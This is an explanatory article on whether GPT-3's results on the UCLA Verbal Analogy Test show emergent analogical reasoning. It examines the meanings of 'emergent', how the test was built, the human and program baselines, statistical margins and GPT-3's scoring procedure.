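# Do large language models acquire analogical reasoning with scale? The evidence from the UCLA Verbal Analogy Test

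## Analogy, language models and three meanings of "emergent"

An analogy is a likeness between relations. Two pairs of words, or two situations, can share a structure even if they have little in common on the surface. Psychologists have long used short word problems to test how well people spot such likenesses. In 2022, Webb, Holyoak and Lu, three psychologists at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), gave several sets of analogy problems to OpenAI's large language model GPT-3. In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), they reported that GPT-3 matched or beat people in most settings, and they described its ability to reason by analogy as emergent. Researchers use "emergent" in at least three ways, and each requires different evidence.

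One of the problem sets was the UCLA Verbal Analogy Test (VAT), 80 items with two answer choices each, which Lu, Wu and Holyoak (2019) had published three years earlier. A typical item is

love : hate :: rich : ?

with the choices *poor* and *wealthy*. The colons stand for "is to" and "as", so the problem runs: love is to hate as rich is to what? The right answer is *poor*. The wrong choice, *wealthy*, is the foil.

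### What solving the item takes

In 1977 the psychologist Robert Sternberg proposed a model of how people solve problems of this form. *Analogy* (Gentner, 2025) lists its components as encoding, inference, mapping, application and response. For this item, a solver takes in the meanings of the words, infers that *love* and *hate* are opposites, matches *rich* with *love* as the first term of its pair, looks for the opposite of *rich*, and answers *poor*. The solver must reject *wealthy* even though it means nearly the same as *rich*.

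If the first pair is instead *rob : steal*, two synonyms from another VAT item, the correct answer becomes *wealthy*. Only the relation between the first two words has changed, so a solver who reliably gets both versions right must be using that relation. Finding the relation in one pair and applying it to another is called relational mapping. A solver who simply chose the word most associated with *rich* would give the same answer both times and get one of them wrong.

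The relation also has to be abstract enough to hold across different subjects. Lu and colleagues point out that *love* and *hate* differ in emotional attitude, while *rich* and *poor* differ in economic status. Applying the emotional difference between *love* and *hate* to *rich* would not produce *poor*. The solver needs the more abstract relation that both pairs share, which is that they are opposites.

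The standard account of this process is structure-mapping theory, which the psychologist Dedre Gentner set out in *Structure-Mapping* (1983). The theory divides what people know about a situation into attributes, which describe one object (the sun is yellow), and relations, which link two or more (a planet revolves around the sun). In an analogy, people discard the attributes and try to keep the relations. Someone who hears that the hydrogen atom is like the solar system concludes that the electron revolves around the nucleus, not that the nucleus is yellow. In Gentner's arithmetic example, the analogy 3:6::2:4 holds because the second number in each pair is twice the first. It is no better than 3:6::200:400, although 3 has more in common with 2 than with 200.

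Only some relations carry over. The sun is both more massive and hotter than the planets, but only the difference in mass carries over to the atom. Gentner explains this with the principle of systematicity, that people prefer relations that belong to a connected system. Mass, attraction and orbit depend on one another, but heat plays no part in that system. Holyoak, who helped to make the VAT, put more weight on the purpose an analogy serves. By 2025, however, Gentner reported general agreement that people align similar relations and match objects by the roles they play.

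The love-and-hate item tests only a small part of that theory. Each pair has a single relation, so systematicity doesn't apply. Because the answer choices are given, the solver also doesn't have to search memory for a suitable word, a process that Petersen, Stevenson and van der Plas (2025), in *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning*, call retrieval. The solver only has to do the mapping, which they regard as the crux of analogical reasoning.

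Psychologists tie analogy to fluid intelligence, the capacity to reason about unfamiliar problems, because people who score well on one tend to score well on the other. A common measure of fluid intelligence is Raven's Progressive Matrices, in which a person works out the rules behind a grid of shapes and picks the missing piece. *Individual differences in strategy use and performance during fault diagnosis* cites two earlier studies that found verbal analogies load highly on fluid intelligence. However, *The Persian adaptation of Baddeley’s 3-min grammatical reasoning test* reports a correlation of .53 between a 41-item verbal analogy test and a short form of Raven's advanced test, so the two tests share only about 28% of their variation.

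People who do well on one type of analogy tend to do well on others. Webb and colleagues therefore take GPT-3's success on a text version of Raven's matrices as evidence that it has acquired the core capabilities underlying analogy. This inference is open to question because the correlations describe how people differ from one another, and skills that go together in people need not go together in a system built and trained very differently.

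### What a language model does with the item

A language model is a program that, given the start of a passage, computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The numbers that determine those probabilities are the model's parameters, and GPT-3 has 175 billion of them. During training, an algorithm works through a large body of text, compares the model's predictions with the tokens that actually follow, and adjusts the parameters slightly to make those tokens more probable. OpenAI trained the original GPT-3 on more than 400 billion tokens, mostly from the web. This training objective, called next-token prediction, has no component specific to analogies.

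The probability of a stretch of text is a product of many small numbers, so researchers usually work with its logarithm, the log probability. Comparing log probabilities lets them give a multiple-choice item to a program that only continues text. Webb and colleagues wrote out each VAT item twice, once with each answer, and counted the answer with the higher log probability as GPT-3's choice. Suppose, with invented figures, that the model gave the correct answer, *poor*, a probability of 0.20 and the wrong answer, *wealthy*, 0.05. The natural logarithms are about −1.6 and −3.0, so the model is marked correct. It would also be marked correct if the probabilities were 0.051 and 0.050. Random guessing between the two answers would be right half the time.

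A prompt is the text that a model continues. In a zero-shot test, the prompt contains the problem, perhaps with an instruction, but no solved examples. In a few-shot test, a few solved examples come before the problem. Neither kind of test changes the model's parameters, but fine-tuning does, because it is further training, usually on a narrower body of material. OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on computer code, then on sample prompts and responses, and then with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a second network learns to predict people's ratings of answers and its predictions guide the training. The final variant, text-davinci-003, produced the main results in the UCLA study.

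### Emergent as "not directly trained"

When Webb and colleagues call analogical reasoning emergent, they mostly mean that GPT-3 can do it zero-shot, "without any direct training". OpenAI trained the model to predict text, and it became able to solve analogies as well. *Emergence of Analogy from Relation Learning*, the paper that introduced the VAT, uses the word in a similar sense in its title. It describes a program that learned relations such as "opposite of" from labelled word pairs and could then solve analogies. In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) also read the GPT-3 study this way, listing it among claims that models have abilities they weren't explicitly trained for. They treat claims about sudden jumps in ability as models get larger as a separate kind.

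It is hard to decide what counts as training. Rogers and Luccioni (2023), in *Position*, point out that "not trained for it" can mean either that the training data contained nothing from which the model could learn the property, or that the data contained plenty and the developers did not know. They saw no evidence that any language model had an emergent property in the first, stronger sense, since researchers had no method for relating a given output to the kinds of evidence in the training text.

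The stronger sense looks especially hard to defend for analogy. Webb and colleagues themselves write that human language is "replete with analogies", and that predicting it accurately probably requires some ability to appreciate them. The weaker sense, that no one set out to teach GPT-3 to solve analogies, is much easier to accept, but it is a modest claim and leaves open whether a smaller model could solve them too.

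### Emergent as "absent in small models, present in large ones"

This claim compares models, so testing a single model cannot establish it. It also depends on what "large" means. Scale can refer to the number of parameters, the amount of training data or the amount of computation, and models that differ on one of these can be similar on another. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of Chinchilla, which has a quarter as many parameters as another model, Gopher, but took a similar amount of computation to train.

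The model size at which an ability appears can also vary between model families. Wei and colleagues counted 14 tasks in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, on which GPT-3 (175 billion parameters) and Google's LaMDA (137 billion) performed close to chance but Google's PaLM did better than chance with only 62 billion. They suggest better training data and differences in architecture as possible reasons. A finding that small models fail at a task may therefore not hold for small models trained differently.

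Rogers and Luccioni raise another problem. If the training data contain material close to the test, a larger model has more capacity to learn it, and so would score higher than a smaller model even if it had no general ability that the smaller one lacked.

### Emergent as "abrupt and unpredictable"

In the definition researchers cite most often, Wei and colleagues call an ability emergent when "it is not present in smaller models but is present in larger models." On its own, that sentence requires only a difference between small and large models, but they add conditions that require a jump. Extrapolating a scaling law, meaning the steady improvement seen across small models, would not have directly predicted the ability. On a graph of performance against scale, they expect results near chance up to some threshold and well above chance beyond it.

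Three-digit addition is a common example of a jump in ability with scale. Krakauer and colleagues cite figures in which a model with 6 billion parameters solved 1% of the problems, one with 13 billion solved 8%, and one with 175 billion solved 80%. The series has no model between 13 and 175 billion parameters, which makes it hard to tell whether accuracy jumped or rose gradually. Rogers and Luccioni argue that results from intermediate sizes would probably show that many such jumps are gradual improvements. Other critics suspect that the scoring rule creates the jump, but that claim needs separate evidence.

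### How the three meanings come apart

To illustrate the differences, suppose researchers take four models, identical except in size, and test them on three kinds of two-choice problem that none of them was trained on. The table gives the hypothetical share of correct answers, with chance at 50%.

| Parameters | Flat curve | Steady curve | Sudden curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 79% | 50% | 50% |
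| 1 billion | 81% | 60% | 50% |
| 10 billion | 80% | 70% | 51% |
| 100 billion | 80% | 80% | 80% |

In the flat curve, every model, regardless of size, solves problems that it had no training on, so the ability is emergent in the sense that Webb and colleagues mainly use. In the steady curve, the smallest model scores at chance and the largest is right four times out of five, so the ability is absent at one end and present at the other. Yet each tenfold increase in size adds ten points, so a straight line through the first three results predicts the fourth. Only in the sudden curve does this method fail, because it predicts a score just above 50%.

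The bottom row is the same in all three columns, so researchers who tested only the largest model would see 80% and could not tell which curve the models followed.

With a few examples in its prompt, GPT-3 set records on two question-answering tests, TriviaQA and PiQA, beating systems fine-tuned for the task. Wei and colleagues nevertheless describe such abilities as "not necessarily emergent", because performance had risen smoothly and predictably with scale.

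Researchers still define "emergent" in different ways. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) presents the definition from Wei and colleagues alongside the objection about scoring. Shu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *A Limit Theory of Foundation Models*, redefine emergence mathematically as the behaviour a model approaches when its size, data and training steps all grow without limit. Krakauer and colleagues want a stricter test drawn from the study of complex systems. They would reserve the word for cases where a model has formed a simpler internal description that it uses to perform the task, whether or not scores jump. Their possible example is a small network trained on moves in the board game Othello, which formed an internal representation of the board without any increase in scale, though they consider the evidence incomplete. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities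 in Large Language Models*, adopt this stricter standard in their survey and note that most of the 137 abilities in the original catalogue remain untested against it. Applying the standard to analogy requires examining the model's internal workings, which cannot be determined from accuracy on the VAT.

### Which meaning fits analogy?

The UCLA study's main argument rests on zero-shot success, but Webb and colleagues also say that human cognitive capacities might emerge "given sufficient training data". After GPT-4 did better than GPT-3 at matching stories with the same causal structure, they thought further scaling would probably help, though they acknowledged that very little was known about how the two models differed. A reader could easily think they had shown that analogical reasoning appears with scale.

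The VAT results cannot show that analogical ability depends on scale, because the four models tested were all variants of GPT-3 built on the same base of 175 billion parameters. The results can therefore support only the meaning of "emergent" in the bottom row of the table. It remains unclear which of the three meanings the wider evidence on analogy supports. To show that the ability depends on scale, researchers need to give the same problems to models of different sizes. To show that it appears abruptly, they need enough closely spaced sizes to distinguish a sudden jump from gradual improvement.

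## How the UCLA Verbal Analogy Test was built and what people score on it

Lu, Wu and Holyoak built the VAT to compare two computer programs. They wanted to understand how anyone learns an abstract relation such as "opposite of" from knowledge about single words. Most earlier computer models of analogy could not learn relations this way. Lu and colleagues had developed one that could, BART (Bayesian Analogy with Relational Transformations), and wanted to see whether the relations it had learned would help it solve analogies. As a baseline they used Word2vec, a program from 2013 that represents words but has no separate representation of relations. They also gave the problems to a group of people for comparison.

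The VAT is therefore quite unlike the standardized school tests that *Verbal Analogy Problem Sets* (Ichien, Lu and Holyoak, 2020) describes as useful sources of analogies for particular stages of development. It has no norms by age or schooling, only the average score of one group of adults. That was enough for its original purpose, because a test can show that one program is clearly better than another without measuring either very precisely, but deciding whether a program is as good as a person takes more precision.

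### The 80 items

The test has 20 items for each of four relations. One item of each type looks like this:

| Relation | A : B | C | Right answer (D) | Foil (D′) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Category | insect : bee | fish | halibut | water |
| Function | build : house | dig | hole | shovel |
| Antonym | late : early | win | lose | capture |
| Synonym | rob : steal | cry | weep | laugh |

Both choices complete a pair with the same C term, so the solver of the first item compares *fish : halibut* with *fish : water*. Lu and colleagues picked foils that people strongly associate with C. *Water* is associated with *fish* at least as strongly as *halibut* is, so a solver who relied on association alone should often choose it. This example doesn't show whether the foils work this way across the test.

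Lu and colleagues' supplement, *Formal Description of BART Model* (2019), lists every item and shows that the foils differ by relation. In the category items, some foils name a part or a place (*vehicle : engine*, *bird : nest*), while others name a member of a neighbouring category (*bird : cat*, *vegetable : apple*). In the antonym items, most foils mean nearly the same as C, such as *final* for *last* or *concur* for *agree*. In the synonym items, most foils are opposites of C, such as *happy* for *sad*. So in about half of the test, the solver usually has to choose between a synonym and an opposite, and only the A:B pair shows which is correct.

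In some items, the two pairs do not share an exact relation. One function item is *hear : ear :: wear : ?*, with *clothes* as the right answer and *woman* as the foil. But an ear is what a person hears with, and clothes are what a person wears. *Open : door :: touch : hands* has the same flaw. Among the antonyms, *somber : cheerful* is supposed to match *lawyer : client*, although lawyers and clients are hardly opposites in the way somber and cheerful moods are. The intended answers are still better than the foils, but someone who worked out the first relation precisely could find that neither choice fits, and might then answer almost at random.

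### How Word2vec picks an answer

Word2vec represents each word as a vector, here a list of 300 numbers. The program derived these numbers from Google News articles by learning to predict which words appear near one another, so words used in similar contexts have similar vectors. Lu and colleagues represented the relation between two words with a difference vector, which they calculated by subtracting one word's vector from the other's.

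For the insect item, the procedure takes the step from *insect* to *bee* and compares it with the step from *fish* to *halibut* and the step from *fish* to *water*. The comparison uses cosine distance, which depends on the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths:

distance(u, v) = 1 − (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The distance is 0 if the vectors point the same way and 1 if they are at right angles. In *Predicting Human Judgments of Relational Similarity*, Snefjella, Ichien and colleagues (2022) state that a program gets an item right if A:B is closer to C:D than to C:D′.

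In an invented example with two numbers per word, *insect* is (4, 1) and *bee* is (1, 2), so the step from *insect* to *bee* is (−3, 1). *Fish* is (4, 5), *halibut* is (2, 6) and *water* is (5, 8). The step from *fish* to *halibut* is (−2, 1), which points in almost the same direction as the step from *insect* to *bee*, at a cosine distance of about 0.01. The step from *fish* to *water* is (1, 3), which is at right angles to the step from *insect* to *bee*, at a distance of 1. The program answers *halibut* because its distance is smaller.

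This works when the same features change in both pairs, as in *king : queen :: man : woman*. It works less well when the relation is the same but different features change, as with *love : hate* and *rich : poor*. The step from *love* to *hate* need not be parallel to the step from *rich* to *poor*, even though both lead to an opposite. Lu and colleagues call this the feature alignment problem, and they designed BART partly to deal with it.

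### How BART picks an answer

BART starts from the same Word2vec vectors but also receives training in relations. Its training material came from a published collection of 3,215 word pairs that covers 79 relations, with human ratings of how typical each pair is. For each relation, Lu and colleagues gave BART 20 good examples and between 64 and 74 counterexamples. The program then learned the relation in three steps:

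1. It computes the 300 differences between the two words in a pair and sorts them by size. For *love* and *hate*, the emotional features should end up near the extremes of the list, and for *rich* and *poor*, the economic ones should. Features that do the same job in different pairs now tend to occupy the same positions. BART keeps the unsorted differences as well, which makes 600 in all.
2. It runs a regression that keeps only the features that help to tell this relation from the others. On average, 127 of the 600 survived.
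3. It estimates a weight for each of the remaining features, together with the uncertainty about that weight.

For given weights w and features f, the probability that a new pair has the relation is 1 / (1 + e^(−w·f)), and BART averages this over the plausible values of the weights. BART does this for every relation, which gives a list of 79 probabilities for each word pair. It then applies the cosine rule to these lists instead of to the difference vectors.

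Suppose there were only three relations: category member, location and synonym. BART might give *insect : bee* the probabilities (0.9, 0.1, 0.2), *fish : halibut* (0.8, 0.2, 0.1) and *fish : water* (0.1, 0.9, 0.1), again using invented numbers. The distance from *insect : bee* is about 0.01 for *fish : halibut* and 0.76 for *fish : water*. BART's actual list covers many relations, so it can also represent *love* and *hate* as both opposites and emotions.

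The VAT is a well-controlled comparison of Word2vec and BART because both programs use the same word vectors and decision rule, so any difference in their scores must come from BART's relation learning. BART's score doesn't measure untrained ability, though, since BART was trained on the general kinds of relation that the test uses. Lu and colleagues report that 94% of the word pairs in the VAT were new to BART. One exception is *rich : poor*, the answer to the love-and-hate item and one of the most typical examples of its relation in the training collection.

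### The scores

| Solver | All 80 items | Lowest relation type | Highest relation type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word2vec | 69% | 55% | 80% |
| BART | 84% | 70% | 95% |
| People (average of 57) | 84% | 81% | 86% |

Word2vec answered about 55 items correctly, and BART and the average person each answered about 67. Relation training thus added about 12 correct answers. BART overtook Word2vec on analogies only after training on about eight positive examples per relation.

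BART's human-level accuracy on the VAT depended on quite specific design choices as well as training. *Formal Description of BART Model* describes an ordinary neural network with one hidden layer that received the same training examples as BART and scored 51%, about chance. Lu and colleagues also removed parts of BART one at a time. Its performance fell by 9% without the sorted features and by 24% without the unsorted ones.

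BART and people had the same average accuracy, but people did about equally well on all four relations, while BART's accuracy varied by 25 points and was lowest on antonyms. Lu and colleagues suggest that BART confused opposites with synonyms because it learned each relation separately. *Friend* and *enemy*, for example, are opposites, but they are also both social roles. Children learn at school that a word can't be both a synonym and an antonym of another, but BART's training didn't teach it this rule.

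Snefjella and colleagues, who work in the same laboratory, later tried three early language models on the VAT: BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2. They put each word pair into the sentence "A is related to B", took the models' internal vectors for the two words, and applied the cosine rule to the difference vectors. Averaged over each model's layers, accuracy was 66% for BERT and RoBERTa and 70% for GPT-2, about the same as Word2vec. The best single layer of GPT-2 reached 80%. These scores depend on the method used to compare the internal vectors, and the models might have scored differently if they had answered by predicting text. Holyoak recalled in UCLA's press release *GPT-3 can reason about as well as a college student* that the laboratory's own model remained the best at analogy problems until the GPT-3 upgrade of December 2022.

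### Who the 57 people were

Lu and colleagues recruited 57 participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. All were in the United States and had at least finished high school. Webb and colleagues reused these results as the human baseline for GPT-3. They describe the group correctly in their main text, but in the Methods section of their preprint they mistakenly call the participants UCLA undergraduates. They corrected this in the journal version. The two groups are easy to confuse because the letter-string experiment in the same study also had 57 participants, who were UCLA undergraduates.

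The slip matters because the headline of UCLA's press release compares GPT-3 with a college student. That fits the tests on digit matrices, letter strings and stories, which UCLA students took. On the VAT, the comparison is with adults who may or may not have gone to college.

Neither Lu and colleagues nor Webb and colleagues report what the Mechanical Turk workers earned, whether the test included attention checks, or whether anyone's answers were excluded. Webb and colleagues plot each person's overall accuracy and refer readers to an online repository for their human data, but neither paper reports accuracy for each item.

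Attention checks would have been useful, since a few careless participants can noticeably lower an average. In their digit-matrix experiment, Webb and colleagues dropped 3 of 43 students who got nearly everything wrong and seemed to be answering at random. If the same proportion of the VAT group had guessed throughout, scoring about 50%, the others would have needed to average about 87% to produce the overall 84%. If one in five had guessed, the others would have averaged 92 or 93%. There is no evidence that anyone did this, but the published details don't rule it out, so a model that matches 84% could still score well below people who were paying attention.

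Much larger human baselines exist for other verbal analogies. In *Do large language models solve verbal analogies like children do?* (2025), Johnson, ter Veen and colleagues used results from 14,006 Dutch children aged 7 to 12, who had solved 872 analogies in an online learning environment. Their scores can't replace the VAT baseline, because the children are a poor stand-in for American adults and the problems are in Dutch.

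### What 80 items can resolve

A program that always gives the same answers will get the same VAT score every time. Researchers, though, usually want to know how well it solves analogies of this kind in general, and the 80 items are only a sample of those. The usual 95% margin of error for a proportion p on n items is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

The margin of error for 84% correct on 80 items is 8 percentage points, so the program's accuracy on a very large set of similar items could plausibly be anywhere from 76% to 92%. For the 20 items of a single relation, the margin is 16 points. A margin of 3 points would require about 570 items.

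The formula also assumes that the items are independent, but they are not fully independent. The 20 category items draw on 12 categories, and five of the items use *bird*. A program with a poor vector for *bird* could get several items wrong for that reason alone, so the true margins are probably somewhat wider.

BART's 15-point lead over Word2vec narrowly passes this check. The margin of error on the difference is about 13 points if we treat the two scores as independent. An item-by-item comparison would be more precise, because both programs answered the same questions, but it would require knowing which items each one missed.

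The evidence for single relations is much weaker. Lu and colleagues write that both programs did better than chance on all four, and the raw percentages were all above 50%. But Word2vec's lowest score, 55%, is 11 items out of 20, and random guessing would score at least that high about 41% of the time. BART's lowest score, 70%, is 14 out of 20, which guessing would match or beat about 6% of the time. BART's apparent weakness on antonyms is a difference of only two or three items from people's scores. The explanation about opposites and synonyms may well be correct, but 20 items are too few to show that BART is weaker on antonyms.

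More items would help. De Varda, Saponaro and Marelli (2025), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models: A Replication with Open-weights Alternatives*, repeated three of the UCLA experiments with a different model and added more story analogies to gain statistical power, but they did not repeat the verbal analogies.

Guessing is a further complication. Suppose a person knows the answer to a share k of the items and guesses blindly on the rest, getting half of those right. The expected score is then

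p = k + (1 − k)/2, which gives k = 2p − 1

On this assumption, 84% correct becomes 68% known, and Word2vec's 69% becomes 38%. The gap doubles from 15 points to 30, but so does the margin of error, so the correction doesn't make the test better at distinguishing solvers. It only shows how much of a raw score could come from guessing.

The assumption of blind guessing is doubtful for this test, because Lu and colleagues chose the foils to be tempting. A person who missed the relation might therefore pick the right answer less than half the time. If such people were right only a quarter of the time, a score of 84% would mean that they knew 79% of the answers. If familiar word associations happened to favour the right answer, the share would instead be lower than 68%. Word2vec always compares two distances and takes the smaller, so it never guesses. For a program, the corrected figure only shows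 how far its score is above chance.

### What "human level" means on this test

The average person got about 13 of the 80 items wrong, or roughly one in six. This is a lot for problems like *rob : steal :: cry : weep*, which offer only two answers. "Human level" on the VAT refers to the average performance of 57 online workers, which many people will exceed.

Most participants may have missed the same items, perhaps loose ones such as *hear : ear :: wear : clothes*. The test would then be partly at fault, and a program could fall short of 100% for the same reason. It is also possible that different people missed different items. If each person had an independent 16% chance of getting any given item wrong, the majority answer of all 57 participants would be right on practically every item, and the 84% average would mostly reflect attention. Only item-by-item results could distinguish these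 explanations, since both are consistent with the same average.

Those results would also show whether a program that scores about as well as people misses the same items. BART and the average person both got about 67 items right, but they could have missed mostly different ones, and the uneven scores across relations suggest that their mistakes differed to some extent.

The same uncertainty applies to programs that outscore people, as GPT-3 later did on parts of the test. A perfect score is only 13 items above the human average, and one cannot tell from the total whether a program gained those items by mapping relations better or by avoiding lapses in concentration.

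## How GPT-3 was tested on verbal analogies and what it scored

Webb and colleagues already had the VAT items and the human scores, so they needed only GPT-3's answers, which they collected without asking the model any questions.

### One item, step by step

For the love-and-hate item, the procedure that Webb and colleagues describe works like this:

1. They write out the analogy with each answer, as *love : hate :: rich : poor* and *love : hate :: rich : wealthy*. In general notation, these are A:B::C:D and A:B::C:D′.
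2. For each version, they read the log probability that GPT-3 gives to the final word, given all the text before it.
3. They count the word with the higher log probability as GPT-3's answer.
4. They add the item and that answer to the prompt, and go on to the next item.

If GPT-3 chose *poor* and the next item was *rob : steal :: cry : ?*, the model would process the completed love-and-hate item followed by *rob : steal :: cry : weep*, and the same text with *laugh* in place of *weep*. By the last item, the prompt contained 79 completed analogies. Webb and colleagues shuffled the items and did not correct GPT-3's answers, so any mistakes stayed in the prompt.

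The answer counted as GPT-3's choice may differ from the word it would have written. GPT-3 would have been marked correct on the first item if it gave *poor* a higher probability than *wealthy*, even if it gave most of its probability to *famous*.

Word frequency can also affect the result. *Water* is much more common than *halibut*, so a model that ignored the relation in *insect : bee :: fish : ?* would probably favour *water*, the foil. In *late : early :: win : ?*, frequency probably helps the model choose correctly, because *lose* is more common than *capture*. The procedure doesn't correct for either effect.

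When GPT-3 splits a word into several tokens, Webb and colleagues averaged the tokens' log probabilities, which keeps a long word from scoring lower simply because it has more tokens. However, averaging can raise the score of a word whose later tokens are easy to predict. Suppose, with invented figures, that the foil is a single token with a probability of 0.10, and the right answer has two tokens, the first with a probability of 0.02 and the second, given the first, with 0.90. The right answer as a whole has a probability of only 0.018, but its average log probability is −2.0, against −2.3 for the foil, so the procedure selects it. Most VAT words are short and common, so this probably affects few items.

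### How people's task differed

People taking the VAT choose between two answers. Someone who is unsure can compare *poor* with *wealthy*, notice that one is an opposite of *rich* and the other a synonym, and then check which of those relations *love* and *hate* have. GPT-3 couldn't use this strategy, because it processed the two versions of each item separately.

GPT-3 had advantages of its own. Webb and colleagues kept every earlier item in its prompt, word for word, to imitate the effects of solving many problems in a row, as people usually do. At 10 to 15 tokens each, all 80 items would take up about a thousand tokens, well within the 4,096 that GPT-3 could process at once. People remember earlier problems only in part, and they also get tired and make careless mistakes.

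The answer format can change how a model compares with people. Webb and colleagues gave GPT-3 and students number puzzles called digit matrices, and had them both produce their own answers and choose from eight options. GPT-3's odds of being right were about 1.9 times the students' when producing answers and 6.3 times when choosing. On the VAT, GPT-3 only chose between answers, so the result doesn't show whether it could have matched people at supplying the missing word.

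### Is a growing prompt still zero-shot?

Webb and colleagues describe GPT-3's performance on verbal analogies as zero-shot. A zero-shot prompt usually means one with no solved examples, and only the first VAT item clearly meets that condition. On average, an item came after about 40 completed ones. If GPT-3 was right 85% of the time, the last item followed about 67 correct analogies and 12 incorrect ones.

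Unlike the examples in an ordinary few-shot prompt, these completed items contain answers the model chose itself, with no indication of which are right. They still show the format and, if most of them are correct, what sort of word belongs at the end.

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced GPT-3, reported that the model's accuracy on analogies from the SAT college entrance exam rose from 53.7% without examples to 65.2% with several. Those examples included correct answers, so a model may benefit less from seeing its own answers, which can be wrong.

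In a separate experiment on the digit matrices, Webb and colleagues kept earlier problems and answers in the prompt as the problems became more complex. GPT-3 did better on complex problems than it had without them, but it did worse on one simple type, probably because it mistook the new rule for the previous one. People showed both effects.

In that experiment, Webb and colleagues contrast the growing prompt with zero-shot presentation. Elsewhere they describe zero-shot as "without any fine-tuning or in-context learning", where in-context learning means learning a task from examples in the prompt. By that standard, the VAT run was not strictly zero-shot, because GPT-3 could learn from dozens of completed analogies in the prompt. It is safer to say that GPT-3 took the test without fine-tuning on it and without seeing an answer key.

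Webb and colleagues cleared the prompt after every comparison in the story analogies, but they don't report doing so on the VAT. Such a run would show how much the earlier items helped. They also don't report repeating the VAT with the items in a different order, which could change the score because each answer becomes part of the prompt for the next item.

### The VAT result

Webb and colleagues report that GPT-3 performed as well as or better than people on the VAT. They chart the scores separately for each relation but print no percentages. Donvito and Lieto (2026), in *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy*, state that GPT-3 beat the human average on three of the study's four sets of verbal analogies. Webb and colleagues describe GPT-3 as slightly weaker than people on one of the other sets, so the VAT is among the three. GPT-3's overall VAT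 score was therefore above the human average of 84%, or at least 68 of the 80 items.

The results for single relations are harder to interpret. People averaged between 81% and 86% on each relation. Each relation had 20 items, so one item changed GPT-3's score by 5 percentage points, and the closest it could come to the human averages was 80% or 85%. One more correct answer could change the conclusion from GPT-3 matching people to GPT-3 outperforming them.

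Webb and colleagues report statistical comparisons with people for the digit matrices, letter strings and stories, but not for the VAT. If each VAT item were an independent trial, a solver with a true accuracy of 84% would get 74 or more items right only about 2% of the time. GPT-3 would therefore have needed about 74 correct answers, or 92.5%, to be clearly better than the average person. On a single relation, a solver with the same accuracy would get all 20 items right about 3% of the time, so even a perfect score would be only moderate evidence that GPT-3 was better.

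Readers can't judge whether the difference between GPT-3 and people is significant by checking whether the error bars in the chart overlap, because the two sets of bars measure different things. The bars for people show the standard error across participants, which indicates how precisely the study measured the average person's performance on these particular items. The bars for GPT-3 show a 95% range based on the number of items, which indicates how well its score might generalize to similar problems.

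### Sternberg and Nigro's analogies

Webb and colleagues also used three other sets of four-term analogies. These and the VAT were the only sets they knew of with data on human performance. One was the set of SAT analogies, and the other two resemble the VAT more closely.

Robert Sternberg and Georgia Nigro published the older of these in 1980. It has 200 items, 40 for each of five relations, four of which also appear in the VAT. The fifth is linear order, as in *month : year :: inch : ?*, where *foot* is the right answer and *length* is the wrong one. Using the same procedure as for the VAT, Webb and colleagues found that GPT-3 did as well as or better than 20 Yale undergraduates.

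With 200 items, the margin of error for a score of 85% is about 5 points, compared with 8 on the VAT. The human average is less certain because it comes from only 20 students at one selective university. Still, the result makes it less likely that GPT-3 matched people on the VAT only because some of the online workers were careless.

### Jones's near and distant analogies

The newer set, which Jones and colleagues published in 2022, has 120 items with two choices each. It covers three relations:

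| Relation | A : B | C | Right answer | Foil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Category | diesel : fuel | bed | furniture | pillow |
| Cause | motion : sickness | drought | famine | rain |
| Composition | steel : scissors | apple | cider | tree |

The human scores come from 241 undergraduates at Wayne State University, the largest human sample among the sets that resemble the VAT. Two of the three relations in this set do not appear in the VAT. GPT-3 scored in the same range as the students but slightly lower on average, so its advantage over people didn't extend to every set of simple verbal analogies.

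Half of the items in this set are semantically near, meaning that A and B are similar in meaning to C and D. The other half are semantically distant. Both people and GPT-3 did worse on the distant items. GPT-3's odds of a right answer (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong) were 3.24 times as high on near items as on distant ones, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.24 to 8.5.

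Suppose, for illustration, that GPT-3 got 75% of the distant items right, which is odds of 3 to 1. Its odds on the near items would then be 9.7 to 1, or about 91% correct. The two ends of the confidence interval would put near-item accuracy at 79% and 96%. The drop could therefore be anywhere from 4 to 21 points, so its size is much less certain than its direction.

Webb and colleagues regard this as a similarity between GPT-3 and people, since people also reason better about meaningful, coherent material. Their evidence is limited because they give an odds ratio only for GPT-3. They show that both did worse on distant items, but not that the drops were similar in size. A system that relied partly on general closeness in meaning could also do worse on distant items, because when the two pairs concern similar things, the first pair makes related words more probable, and the right answer may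 be one of them.

### Had GPT-3 seen the items before?

The VAT had been public since 2019, so its items could have been in GPT-3's training data. Lu and colleagues listed all 80 in their supplement, and Ichien and colleagues' 2020 inventory included them in a downloadable file. Webb and colleagues thought the web crawl in GPT-3's training data was unlikely to contain that file, because they knew of no web page that displayed the items directly. They acknowledged that OpenAI could have added the test deliberately.

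To check whether GPT-3 had memorized the verbal analogies, researchers gave it only the first pair of words from a problem and looked at whether it would complete the rest. They found no evidence that it had memorized any of them.

This check can detect a model that recites whole items, but it provides little evidence of whether the model is familiar with the individual pairs. *Rich* and *poor* often appear together in ordinary writing, so a model could assign *poor* a high probability after *rich* without having seen the VAT.

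### Four variants of one model

The scores described so far belong to text-davinci-003. In their supplement, Webb and colleagues also report VAT results for three earlier variants of GPT-3. OpenAI built each variant by giving the previous one more training:

| Variant | Training that OpenAI added | Result on the VAT |
|---|---|---|
| davinci | Original training on web text | Relatively good |
| code-davinci-002 | Next-token prediction on public code | Near chance |
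| text-davinci-002 | Fine-tuning on example prompts and responses | Good |
| text-davinci-003 | Reinforcement learning from human feedback | Good, with the best results across all tasks |

The variant trained on code did poorly on the VAT but well on digit matrices and letter strings. Like computer code, those problems use simple symbols in regular patterns. Webb and colleagues suggest that training on code made the model better at such patterns but worse at real-world relations. They think fine-tuning on prompts and responses may have helped the next variant combine both abilities. They note that OpenAI may also have given the later variants more training on ordinary text.

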